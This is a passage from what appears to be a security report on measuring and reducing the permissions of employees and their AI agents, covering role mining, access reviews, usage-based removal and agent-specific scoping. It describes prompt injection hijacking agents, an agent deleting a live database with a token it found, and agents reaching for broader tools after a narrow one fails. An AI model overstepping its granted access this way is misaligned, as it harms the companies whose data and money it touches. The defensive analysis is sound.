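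An account may also have several ways in. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, add up the chance of each, multiplied by what it would expose. If an attacker has a 5% chance of hijacking the manager's agent and a 2% chance of stealing her password, this gives 7% of 390, or 27.3. The sum counts the damage twice if both happen. When the two are independent, the exact chance is

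1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%

and the expected damage is 26.9. The simple sum can never be too low, and it is close enough when the chances are small. If each were 50%, it would give 100% instead of 75%. Taipale and Lainio don't estimate the chances themselves, and leave companies to supply their own.

Multiplying averages can seriously understate the risk because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses detection and expands the agent's reach at the same time. In their simulation, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. They chose the simulation's inputs for illustration, so 2.1 isn't an estimate for real companies.

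### Worst cases and forecasts

A blast radius of 2,390 is a worst case, reached only if the attacker finds every permission, each one works and nobody steps in. Attackers usually want something specific and may stop once they have it.

*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) describes a way to estimate what an attacker is likely to reach. It gives each arrow in the graph a chance of success, multiplies the chances along a path and combines separate paths to the same point. If the attacker has a 50% chance of noticing that the manager can reset passwords and a 50% chance of getting past the administrator's other login checks, the path has a 25% chance of success. The expected reach is then

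390 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 890

A second, independent path with a 20% chance of success would raise the combined chance to 40% and the expected reach to 1,190. These figures are more realistic than 2,390 if the chances are right, but companies rarely have good data on those chances. Shi and colleagues also prove that no general method can determine in advance whether any given agent will ever break its rules. Useful estimates for particular agents are still possible, but the proof is a reason to set limits that hold whatever the agent does.

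The worst case can be much worse than what usually happens. Almost every machine that Dunagan and colleagues sampled could have started a large attack, yet at the time they knew of no identity snowball attack on any large company's internal network.

A calculated worst case can also be too low, because it includes only the permissions and paths someone has recorded. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the live database with a token it found while working on something else. An estimate that left out that token would have omitted the most damaging thing the agent could do.

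## Role mining: computing roles from existing permissions

A company with thousands of accounts can't correct each one by hand, so it may try to redesign the roles through which people get their permissions. It can work from the top down by studying what each job involves, but that takes a lot of staff time. Role mining works from the bottom up, using an algorithm to compute a set of roles that would produce the permissions people already hold. The new roles are usually tidier, but whether they are safer depends on how the algorithm handles permissions nobody needs.

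### A worked example

Ana and Ben work in sales, Chloe and Eve work in billing, and Dev covers for both teams. A 1 in the table means the person holds the permission.

| | View customers | Edit customers | Export customers | View invoices | Issue refunds | Delete invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
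| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three of these 18 entries are unneeded. Ben can delete invoices because he used to work in accounts. Ana and Ben can export the customer list, but only Dev, who writes a monthly report, has any reason to.

Role mining replaces the table with two others, one for the roles each person has and one for the permissions in each role.

| | Sales | Billing | Invoice deletion |
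|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 1 | 0 |

| | View customers | Edit customers | Export customers | View invoices | Issue refunds | Delete invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invoice deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A person should hold a permission if at least one of their roles contains it. Blundo and Cimato (2012), in *Constrained Role Mining*, write this as a Boolean product. With *k* roles, the entry for person *i* and permission *j* is

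*x*ᵢⱼ = (*y*ᵢ₁ ∧ *z*₁ⱼ) ∨ (*y*ᵢ₂ ∧ *z*₂ⱼ) ∨ … ∨ (*y*ᵢₖ ∧ *z*ₖⱼ)

where *y* comes from the table of people and roles, *z* comes from the table of roles and permissions, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". For Dev and refunds, this gives

(1 ∧ 0) ∨ (1 ∧ 1) ∨ (0 ∧ 0) = 1

Dev gets the right to view customers from two roles. Ordinary multiplication would make that entry 2, but the Boolean product keeps it at 1.

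Two roles could not reproduce the table. Ben's right to delete invoices, Ana's right to edit customers and Chloe's right to view invoices must come from three different roles, because if any two came from the same role, someone would gain a permission they don't have.

The three roles reproduce all 18 entries, including the three unneeded ones. Ben's leftover permission becomes its own role, which an administrator might later give to somebody else. Frank, Buhmann and Basin warn in *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2018) that the more closely new roles fit the existing permissions, the more existing mistakes they are likely to carry over. An exact solution would leave the sales operations manager with the same 100 permissions, and her agent's direct reach would still be 390.

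### Finding the fewest roles

Companies want few roles because someone has to maintain each one, but finding the smallest possible number is hard. Six permissions can form 63 different sets, and 100 can form about 10³⁰. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (Tripunitara, 2024) explains that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Even getting reliably close to the smallest number is hard.

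Exact methods look for groups of people who share a set of permissions. They need to consider only groups that can't be extended by another person or permission without giving someone new access. The example has five such groups. One is Ben alone with all four of his permissions, which would replace the invoice deletion role without changing what he can do. Tripunitara's method lists all these groups and uses a general-purpose optimiser to choose the fewest that cover the table. It solved more than half of the 37 cases in a recent benchmark. The number of groups can grow exponentially, so for the other cases Tripunitara used a faster method that turns large groups into roles but may not find the fewest roles.

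Blundo and Cimato's method is even faster. It finds the person with the fewest permissions, makes those permissions a role, sets aside everyone whose permissions the roles now cover, and repeats. In the example, it might start with a role made from Ana's three permissions, then make one from Chloe's, which also covers Eve and Dev, and finish with one from Ben's four.

Their method can also limit the number of permissions in a role. With a limit of two, the example needs four roles: one for viewing customers, one for editing and exporting them, one for viewing invoices and issuing refunds, and one for deleting invoices. An administrator could then let an agent view customers and do nothing else, but the employees would still hold the same 18 permissions.

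Exact role mining doesn't always simplify a company's records. Blundo and Cimato tested their method on real data from HP. In one dataset, 3,477 users of HP's network held 105,205 permissions between them. The method covered all of these with 197 roles, and the two new tables, which list each user's roles and each role's permissions, had only 14,752 entries in total. In another dataset, from one of HP's customers, the method needed 276 roles to cover 277 distinct permissions, and the number of entries rose slightly, from 45,427 to 45,702.

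### Treating rare permissions as mistakes

An algorithm can remove excess permissions only if it doesn't have to reproduce the original table exactly. Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* that adding a permission can create a security problem and removing one can stop somebody from working. Their method lets a company forbid either change, for everyone or for particular users.

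Suppose the company in the example wants only two roles. If the algorithm may only remove permissions, it can get there with one change, removing Ben's right to delete invoices. If it may only add permissions, its best option is to add invoice deletion to the sales role, which gives Ana and Dev a dangerous permission they never had. A company that asks for fewer roles without forbidding additions could make its over-permissioning worse. Crampton and colleagues compute the best trade-offs between the number of roles and the number of changes, and leave the choice to the company.

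Frank and colleagues think that looking for the fewest roles is the wrong approach. They assume that a hidden set of sensible roles produced most of the table and that exceptions crept in later, and they look for the roles most likely to have done so. In their main model, each role has some probability of lacking each permission, and

P(a person lacks a permission) = *β*₁ × *β*₂ × …

with one factor for each of the person's roles. If the sales role has a 10% chance of lacking the export permission and the billing role has a 90% chance, someone with both roles has a 9% chance of lacking it.

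The model also includes random entries, so Ben's right to delete invoices could come from either a role that only he has or a random exception. The exception is usually the more likely explanation, so the new roles would leave that permission out. In tests on artificial data, Frank and colleagues replaced up to 75% of the entries with random ones. Their models wrongly left out at most 8% of permissions and wrongly granted at most 7.5%.

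Real excess is harder to remove because much of it isn't random. It spreads when newcomers copy their colleagues' permissions or when people share a role. In the example, all three people who do sales work can export the customer list, so the model would treat that as a normal part of the job. It misses much of the excess that a whole team shares, though it is good at finding odd leftovers from old jobs.

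A rare permission may also be essential. The algorithm treats the only person who can restore a company's backups the same way as Ben. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exception without more information. They suggest using it to rank the exceptions by likelihood for an expert to check, which is much less work than checking every permission.

### Testing roles on new users

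Frank and colleagues judged roles by how well they fit users the algorithm hadn't seen. They set aside a random fifth of the users and computed roles from the rest. They then gave each user they had set aside the roles of the most similar remaining user. The error is the share of permission entries this gets wrong, counting both permissions wrongly granted and permissions wrongly withheld. They ran the test five times on each data set, with a different random split each time.

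The table compares their main model with a method that only tries to reproduce the existing permissions as closely as possible. Most people lack most permissions, so even roles that granted nothing would have a low error. The third column gives an estimate of that error, based on Blundo and Cimato's description of the same data.

| HP data set | Users × permissions | Granting nothing | Main model | Close-fit method |
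|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 10,021 × 277 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Americas small | 3,477 × 1,587 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Firewall 1 | 365 × 709 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Firewall 2 | 325 × 590 | 19.0% | 3.4% | 19.5% |
| Domino | 79 × 231 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| EMEA | 35 × 3,046 | 6.8% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

The main model did far better on the two firewall data sets, where the close-fit method was no better than granting nothing. On the Customer and EMEA data, all five methods that Frank and colleagues tried were worse than granting nothing. EMEA has only 35 users, so each test covered about seven people. The main model also had the lowest error at a company with 4,900 users and 1,300 permissions.

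However, roles score well on this test if they predict the permissions people hold, whether or not those people need them. If everyone in sales can export the customer list, a sales role that includes exporting will score better than one that doesn't.

The test also matches people by their existing permissions, which a new employee doesn't have yet, so an administrator has to choose the newcomer's roles using something else, such as their job. At the large company, Frank and colleagues measured how much knowing a fact about each person reduces the uncertainty about who holds a permission. On average, the person's organisational unit removed 87.8% of the uncertainty, while their job code removed only 49.7%, though the researchers had expected it to be highly informative.

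They then adjusted their model to favour similar roles for people in the same unit. Up to a point, this made roles much easier to predict from the unit without significantly increasing the error. It could also help to reveal Ben's leftover permission, since nobody else in sales has it. But permissions may be so predictable from the unit partly because its members have copied one another's, in which case their shared excess is predictable too.

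### Mining what people use

Usage logs can reveal excess permissions that a whole team shares. In an IBM patent, *Role mining with user attribution using generative models*, Chari, Molloy and Park (2015) analyze these logs with techniques for finding topics in documents. In effect, they treat each person as a document, each action as a word, and each role as a topic.

Suppose that over 90 days Ana and Ben exported nothing and Ben deleted no invoices. Eve issued no refunds, because she does so only when Chloe is on holiday. The table of permissions people used has 14 entries, and reproducing it takes at least four roles. One solution has a role for viewing and editing customers, one for viewing customers and invoices, one for refunds and one for exports. This removes all three unneeded permissions, but Eve won't be able to issue refunds the next time Chloe is away.

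*Mining Domain-Based Policies* (Zhang and Fong, 2023) treats actions missing from a log as unknown rather than forbidden. Its algorithm sorts devices into as few groups as possible, allowing or denying each unknown action as needed. If an algorithm could do the same with the four unused permissions in the example, it would need only two roles. Eve would keep her right to issue refunds, but Ana and Ben would also keep their right to export customers, and only Ben's right to delete invoices would be removed. If a log contained no refusals and the algorithm could allow any unknown action, the simplest result would be a single group that could do everything.

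Mining can also produce rules based on attributes, such as a person's department or a file's type, instead of roles. Sanders and Yue (2019) tried this on 4.7 million logged events from Amazon's cloud. Their rules left people with fewer excess permissions, and fewer missing ones, than a role-based approach did. In an ETH Zurich thesis, Cotrini argues that mining logs can produce tighter policies than people write by hand.

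### Giving a mined role to an agent

A role that gives employees only the permissions they need is usually still too broad for an agent with a single task. If Dev's agent gets the billing role to look up an invoice, it can also issue refunds. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. That is much easier for an agent, because its task arrives as text that a program can read.

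A company could instead mine roles from what its agents do. *Mining Permission Request Patterns from Android and Facebook Applications* (2012) did something similar for apps, using a probabilistic model first developed for role mining to find sets of permissions that apps tend to request together.

In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) computed roles for agents on 325 simulated tasks with 160 tools. They compared their system, also called PRISM, with two older kinds of role mining that used records of the agents' tool calls, including the noise-tolerant method from Crampton and colleagues. Blast radius here means the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach by starting from the most useful tool and feeding each tool's output into the next.

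| Method | Roles | Tools per role | Tasks completed | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Conventional role mining | 18.3 | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Noise-tolerant role mining | 15.6 | 19.0 | 67.8% | 61.7% |
| PRISM | 6.7 | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

The older methods removed tools that agents needed but rarely used, and kept dangerous ones they used often. The noise-tolerant method gave each role fewer tools than conventional mining, but the blast radius was slightly larger.

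PRISM tests whether an agent needs a tool by taking it away and running the task again:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one task, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It used the command line to search the logs in 31% of runs, so a method based on frequency would have let it keep this powerful tool. But when Luo and colleagues removed the command line, the agent read a copy of the logs instead and did about as well. Removing the tool for reading files cut the agent's success rate from 93% to 5%, so that tool's necessity was 0.88. When they replaced the removal tests in PRISM with frequency counts and changed nothing else, the blast radius roughly doubled to 31.2%, and the agents completed only 69.5% of tasks.

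Luo and colleagues ran 64 such tests for this one kind of task. A company could hardly remove an accountant's permissions 64 times to check whether the work still got done, so role mining may work better for agents than for people. But PRISM's results come from simulations with older models, such as GPT-4o, and the roles may fail if agents are given new kinds of task. The roles are also broader than a single task requires. A task took 6.8 steps on average, so most tasks probably needed fewer than the 9.9 tools in an average role.

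A task sometimes has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30–33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which programs use to reach a company's Microsoft data, at least two sets of permissions were each enough and neither contained the other. For Google the figure was 3.2%. One Microsoft task, listing and creating grants of access to applications, needs either of two permissions. One allows 355 kinds of request and the other only 11, but each allows something the other doesn't. Microsoft rates both at its highest risk level, so a company that wants the safer one has to compare what each would let an attacker do.

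## Access reviews and the removal of unused permissions

A company can also keep its roles and remove individual permissions that people no longer need. In an access review, managers or system owners confirm or revoke each person's permissions. In usage-based removal, the company revokes permissions that, according to its activity logs, have not been used for a set period. Reviewers usually know what the job involves but tend to approve almost everything. Usage-based removal revokes unused permissions that a reviewer might approve, but logs can't show what someone will need next year, and they become harder to interpret once an agent works through the same account.

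### One cycle of a review

Regulations require many companies to hold access reviews. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Basel III banking rules and the American health records law HIPAA. A yearly review is usually enough, but some companies hold one every quarter in case too few people take part in any one of them.

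A review cycle starts when the company sends a list to each reviewer, who may be a line manager, an application owner or a security administrator. In a tutorial from Oracle, which sells review software, employees check their own access and their line managers review it too. In Zilla's *Access Reviewer Experience*, a guide to a similar product, the manager sees a list of everyone who reports to them and the systems each person can use. The manager marks each permission "Maintain" or "Revoke", or passes the decision to someone who knows more, and certifies the whole list at the end.

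A decision to revoke a permission has no effect until someone carries it out. In a survey by Zluri, another vendor, companies were least likely to have automated this step. Nearly half of those that had automated some or all of their reviews still removed permissions by hand. If a manager decides in March to revoke a permission but an administrator doesn't remove it until June, an attacker who hijacks the employee's agent in April can still use it.

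### Approval without scrutiny

Reviewers revoke few permissions. In a dissertation on access management, Kern (2026) describes a review at a large telecommunications provider in which reviewers made 71,464 decisions about 10,891 employees and kept 93.9% of the permissions. Baumer and colleagues cite a real company whose reviewers revoked only 1.2%, which would mean they kept 98.8%. Both figures seem to come from the same case study, and neither source explains the difference.

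The ten access-management experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations were excessive. If the same share was excessive at the telecommunications provider, and every revocation was correct, its reviewers removed 27% of the unneeded permissions at the higher revocation rate and 5% at the lower one.

In the earlier example, an employee gained 30 unneeded permissions a year. If an annual review caught 27% of the excess, the excess would level off at about 80 permissions. If the review caught only 5%, the excess would grow past 500, though that would take decades and most employees would have left by then.

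The investment bank described earlier removed a much larger share of permissions, perhaps because it asked employees before their managers, and people usually know their own work best. The bank may also have had more unused permissions to begin with.

Managers approve permissions carelessly partly because they have so many decisions to make. Participants in an experiment by Baumer and colleagues took about eight seconds over each one. At that pace, a manager with ten staff who each held 1,500 permissions, the average in Oso's study, would need about 34 hours. Reviews therefore have to group permissions into larger units, such as roles, or cover only some of them. The telecommunications review involved fewer than seven decisions per employee. But a manager who approves a role because an employee needs some of its permissions also approves the rest.

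The consequences of a mistake also give managers a reason to approve access. Missing access causes trouble sooner than excess access, and everyone knows which manager revoked it. A manager who approves an unneeded permission shares the blame with everyone who approved it in earlier reviews.

Pressure on reviewers doesn't necessarily make them more careful. One of the experts worked at an insurance company that required a written note for each permission, and a reviewer there entered question marks every time to get past the check. Another expert's colleagues set up filters that moved review reminders into a folder they never opened.

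### Attempts to improve reviewers' decisions

A clearer display can make access reviews faster without making them much more accurate. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded from interviews that reviewers need to know about the employee, their job, their current access, and how that access has changed. They designed an interface called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in an experiment with 340 participants. Participants were more efficient with AuthzMap in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Jaferian, in *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives the number of participants as 430 but reports the same gains. AuthzMap would save managers time but would do little to help a company find more unneeded permissions.

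Baumer and colleagues tested the effect of preselecting an answer. Their 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, reviewed 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department, half of them unneeded. A one-page description of the department contained everything they needed to decide correctly. One group started with no answers selected, one with "accept" selected for every permission, and one with "reject". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average accuracy and number of revocations in each group.

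| Answer selected in advance | Average time | Unneeded permissions revoked (of 80) | Needed permissions revoked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 60 | 8 |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 59 | 7 |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 64 | 13 |

Participants who started with no answers selected left a quarter of the unneeded permissions in place, even though they had all the information on one page. Those who started with "reject" selected revoked more permissions, both needed and unneeded. Baumer and colleagues write that this group revoked fewer unneeded permissions, but their averages imply that it revoked about four more. The groups differed significantly in how many permissions they revoked, but not in overall accuracy.

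Managers would probably do worse than these students. In a real company most permissions are legitimate, so the unneeded ones are harder to spot, and a manager who revokes access may upset a colleague. In the experiment, the six participants who finished in six minutes or less were much less accurate than average, so a company could ask someone else to check suspiciously quick reviews.

Software can also look for wrong approvals after a review. Kern describes a method that builds a model of each reviewer from that person's decisions, then uses the other reviewers' models to predict what the decision should have been. Models based on more relevant experience get more weight. On part of the telecommunications data, the method flagged 33 decisions as possible mistakes, and the company's experts confirmed 30. This result doesn't show how many mistakes the method missed. The models are also trained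 on decisions by people who approve nearly everything, so they are unlikely to flag a permission that every reviewer wrongly approves.

### Suggestions from AI

Some review software now uses AI to recommend an answer for each permission. Oleria's *Let managers certify their team's access in 30 minutes with usage evidence* advertises such recommendations, along with evidence of whether anyone has used the permission and a way to accept matching items in bulk. At the pace of Baumer and colleagues' participants, a manager could make about 220 individual decisions in 30 minutes, and would need the bulk option to finish a longer list in that time.

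The experiment gives a rough idea of how much the quality of suggestions matters. Half the permissions were unneeded, so "accept" and "reject" were each the right answer half the time. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right. Participants revoked 64 of the 80 unneeded permissions and 7 needed ones when it was right, compared with 59 unneeded and 13 needed ones when it was wrong.

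This evidence suggests that perfect suggestions would still leave 16 unneeded permissions in place, and that terrible ones would do limited harm. But the participants saw the same answer selected on every line, so they had little reason to treat it as advice. A manager who thinks an AI has examined each permission may follow its suggestions much more closely, and their quality would then matter far more, especially if the manager accepts them in bulk.

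### Agents in a review

An access review that lists permissions by employee can easily overlook employees' agents, because an agent with delegated access uses permissions already listed under the employee's name. A manager may let a trusted salesperson keep the right to export customer data without knowing that the salesperson's agent, which reads emails from strangers, can export it too.

An agent with its own account may not appear on any manager's list, since it isn't on anyone's staff. The company has to name someone to review the account. Veza found that 8% of accounts had no owner in personnel records, which suggests that companies often fail to name a reviewer for accounts in general.

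The reviewer also needs to check whether an agent itself needs each permission the employee holds. A finance manager may need permission to approve payments, while the agent that summarises the manager's invoices does not. If the list shows only the manager's permissions, the reviewer will correctly approve the payment permission and leave the agent able to use it.

### Removing permissions nobody has used

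Usage-based removal identifies unused permissions from activity logs rather than a reviewer's memory. The company lists the permissions each account or role holds and collects the activity logs for each one over a period, often 90 days. It matches each logged action to the permission that allowed it, then removes the permissions with no matches or asks someone to approve their removal. If the removal stops anyone from working, an administrator restores the permissions they need.

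Moolrajani used this approach on the quality-assurance role at Motive, in three steps:

| Step | Permissions removed | Permissions left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 763 |
| Remove access to types of resource nobody used | 145 | 618 |
| Remove other permissions nobody used | 142 | 476 |
| Remove permissions people rarely used | 190 | 286 |

The last step went beyond removing unused access. People had used all 190 of those permissions at least once, and they made up 40% of everything Motive removed. Moolrajani's slides put the cut-off at an under-utilised ratio of 0.90 in one place and 0.95 in another. Either could remove a permission that somebody uses constantly. If one of 20 engineers used a permission on all 64 working days in a 90-day period, its utilisation would be

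(64 ÷ 90) × (1 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.036

and its under-utilised ratio would be 0.964. That engineer would lose the permission even though their work depended on it every day. Moolrajani doesn't report how many people had to ask for permissions back.

A better remedy in such a case is to give the permission only to the one person who uses it. Motive did something similar with its platform-admin role, which gave 29 people 75 permissions each. After it split the role according to people's work, with a separate role for database administrators, the average fell to 32 per person.

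Motive also automated the procedure with a program that generates new policies every week from the last 90 days of activity. This should stop unused permissions from building up again, but a permission that people need only once a year could disappear every year.

### Finding the tightest policy that fits the log

Removing whole permissions leaves people able to use the remaining ones on far more data than they touch. IAM-PolicyRefiner, the Amazon tool behind *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, also limits which resources each permission covers. Given an AWS policy and a log, it looks for a new policy that satisfies

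logged requests ⊆ requests the new policy allows ⊆ requests the old policy allows

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Many policies would satisfy this, including the old one. The tool chooses the one that allows the fewest requests while keeping the old policy's structure, so that an administrator can easily see what has changed.

In the paper's example, an instructor lets teaching assistants use any operation whose name begins with "Get" on any file in a course's storage. The log shows that they used only GetObject, which downloads a file, and only on files in the "fall" folder. IAM-PolicyRefiner replaces the wildcard with GetObject and limits the permission to that folder, because "fall/" is the longest prefix that all the logged file paths share. Similarly, the encryption requests in the log all came from network addresses beginning with 10.226, so the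 new policy accepts encryption requests only from addresses with that prefix.

The new policy still allows some requests that nobody has made. A policy that listed only the logged files would be tighter, but then the assistants couldn't open new work that students submitted.

The researchers tested the tool on 11 real roles from four AWS accounts that colleagues had volunteered, with three months of logs for each. On average, it removed 76% of the operations a role allowed and narrowed or removed 88% of the resource settings. By the paper's counts, the cuts in operations ranged from 43% to 99%, and one role went from 726 operations to 20.

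They also checked whether the new policies would block later work, by building them from the first part of each log and testing them on the whole log. Policies built from the first 5% of requests allowed every request for six of the 11 roles. With the first 10%, one role's policy still refused 38% of all requests. With the first half, no policy refused any requests. The roles that needed more data had started by creating resources or writing data to them, and only later deleted those resources or moved the data elsewhere.

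These results are encouraging for regular work, but all the requests came from the same three months, so the test couldn't show whether a policy would block an annual task. Both people and software use AWS roles, and software tends to behave more predictably.

Another version of the tool starts from operations that AWS has reported as unused for 180 days and adds a rule that forbids them. At first it proposed forbidding every operation, because the unused ones belonged to different services and the only pattern that matched all their names was a single asterisk. After the researchers let the tool list several names and patterns, it cut the operations that six roles allowed by an average of 57%.

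### Adding conditions to a rule

IAM-PolicyRefiner can only narrow settings already in the old policy. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can add new conditions to policies written in Cedar, another Amazon policy language.

Suppose a conference lets every member of its programme committee read every submitted paper, but all the logged requests are from members reading papers in their own research area. Restricter picks some requests that the rule allows but nobody has made. It then searches for a condition that would refuse at least one of these and still allow every logged request. Here, the condition is that the member's area must match the paper's. Restricter adds it to the rule and repeats the search until it finds no new conditions.

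Such a condition could greatly reduce what a compromised agent can reach. An agent working for one committee member could no longer read all the conference's papers, although the member would still have permission to read papers. A company could get the same benefit from a rule that lets salespeople open only their own customers' records.

Wu and colleagues tested Restricter on simulated data because real policies and logs are hard to obtain. They modelled a classroom system and a conference system, deliberately loosened eight rules, and generated logs that reflected the original rules. They report in their introduction that Restricter tightened six of the eight as intended, but their detailed results suggest five: all three classroom rules and two of the five conference rules. Restricter partly tightened the other three. They want administrators to check each proposed change, which is easier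 because Restricter only adds conditions to existing rules.

### Why clean-ups fail or don't last

The most obvious danger is that a company removes permissions it will need, such as those for the annual and emergency tasks discussed earlier. It can exempt permissions for the tasks it knows about, or make removed permissions easy to restore. Some tools make restoring them harder than necessary. Okta's *Security access reviews* explains that reviewers can restore access they revoked during a review, but only until it closes.

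Logs can also be incomplete. If a system records changes but not reads, every read permission will look unused. Kern adds that companies may have no access logs, that logs can be ambiguous, and that the law may restrict their use because they let employers monitor staff.

Kern suggests using records of changes to accounts and permissions instead. These might show, for example, that people who leave a department usually lose a certain role soon afterwards. Anyone who has left but still holds the role then stands out. At a pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities, Kern and colleagues found 20 strong patterns of this kind and 1,157 role assignments that contradicted them.

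The company's experts looked at some of the 1,157 cases and agreed that they included likely excess access, but a full investigation would have taken too much work. Many clean-ups could stall at the same point. The security team can list suspicious permissions but often doesn't know whether an employee's job requires them, while the employee's manager knows the job but may not understand what the permissions do. The permissions remain unless somebody has the time and authority to settle each case.

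Removed permissions can return, because administrators often grant too many when they fix an access problem. Xu (2017) studied how administrators respond when a system refuses a legitimate request, and found that many security mistakes came from trial and error. An administrator under pressure may keep adding permissions until the request works and then leave all of them in place. Suppose a company removes 80 permissions from an employee who needs eight of them. If an administrator restores five permissions to fix each problem, the employee gets 40 back, 32 of them unneeded.

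### When an agent's activity looks like the employee's

Usage-based removal assumes that activity on an employee's account reflects what the employee does, which may not be true if the employee has delegated access to an agent. If a service records only the employee's name when the agent makes a request, the log won't show which of them made it. Any permission the agent uses will then look like one the employee uses, even if neither of them needs it.

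An agent doesn't have to use a permission often to protect it from removal. Suppose a company keeps every permission that someone has used at least once in 90 days. If the agent carries out *n* tasks in that time, and each has a chance *p* of using a particular unneeded permission, the chance that the permission looks used is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that does 20 tasks on each of 64 working days does 1,280 tasks. If one task in 10,000 uses a given permission, the chance that the agent uses it at least once in that time is 12%. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is 72%. At the higher rate, about 60 of the sales operations manager's 83 unused permissions would look used, and the clean-up would remove only about 23.

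These rates are invented, but agents do sometimes use more access than a task requires. In the tests described earlier, they often switched to a more powerful tool after a narrower one failed. A few temporary errors in a 90-day period could therefore keep a dangerous permission in place.

Access reviews that show usage are vulnerable to the same problem. A manager who sees that someone used a permission yesterday will probably keep it, and an AI that bases its recommendations on the same log is likely to suggest keeping it too.

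If an attacker hijacks an agent and exports the customer list, the log will record a use of the export permission. IAM-PolicyRefiner would then keep that permission, because it preserves access for every logged request. Its designers assume that the log contains no malicious requests, because developers often run applications in a trial mode before opening them to users. That assumption is less reasonable for an agent that has been reading outside emails for three months. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that logs may contain accidental or malicious access, and say that Restricter can be extended to refuse some logged requests. Someone would still have to identify which requests to refuse.

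Companies can avoid much of the confusion by recording the agent's actions separately from the employee's, for instance by marking requests made with the agent's token. They can then see which permissions only the agent has used. They shouldn't automatically take those away from the employee, because the employee may have handed a monthly report over to the agent, and an agent with delegated access loses any permission its user loses. The company has to find out whether the agent's task required each permission, which it can do by running the task again without that permission, as in the PRISM experiments, preferably on a test copy of the data.

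## Giving the agent narrower permissions than its user

A company can also leave an employee's permissions alone and limit only the agent. Agent-specific scoping means choosing in advance a fixed set of permissions, narrower than the user's, that covers the agent's range of work. For example, the sales operations manager could keep her permission to reset passwords without giving it to her agent. That change alone would cut the agent's weighted reach, counting the administrator's account, by about 84%. She would still have access to anything she needs only once a year, because her own permissions wouldn't change.

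Something outside the model has to enforce the limit, because text that an attacker plants can override an instruction such as "never reset passwords." Microsoft warns companies not to rely on prompts in place of hard authorization boundaries.

### Five places to enforce a limit

Suppose a shop has an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, and an attacker controls everything the model writes but not the software around it. The damage the attacker can do depends on where the shop enforces its limits on the agent.

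The shop can give the agent its own account with a support role. The shop's systems then refuse any request outside that role, whatever the model outputs. An attacker who controls the agent can't reach the payroll, but can still look up every customer's orders and refund any of them.

If the agent works through an employee's account instead, the shop can narrow the scopes of its token. The attacker can then do anything that both those scopes and the employee's own permissions allow. The shop can choose only from the scopes each service offers, and some are very broad. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Slack, a workplace chat service, where the standard permission to send messages typically lets an agent message anyone in the workspace.

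The shop can also shorten the list of tools the model sees. If the program that runs tool calls rejects unlisted tools, the attacker can't use them. But the token the tools use may allow more than they do, and an agent that can run commands may be able to use the token directly. A shorter list also doesn't control how the agent uses the remaining tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three packages that developers use to build agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent has but don't check whether each call is authorised with the values the model has filled in.

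A gateway that inspects each call before it runs can check those values. It might allow refunds only up to $50 and only to the card that paid for the order. The attacker could still have the agent issue 1,000 refunds of $50, for a total of $50,000, unless the gateway keeps a running count. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

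Finally, the order database can enforce its own rule, such as returning only the orders of the customer in the current conversation. This works even if the attacker bypasses the tools and the gateway, because every request for orders still has to go through the database. The attacker can still misuse that one customer's orders. Microsoft recommends that every service check each call itself instead of trusting the program that sent it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* adds that each call should carry the identities of both the agent and the user, which would let a service apply a stricter rule to the agent.

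### Finding the narrowest scopes

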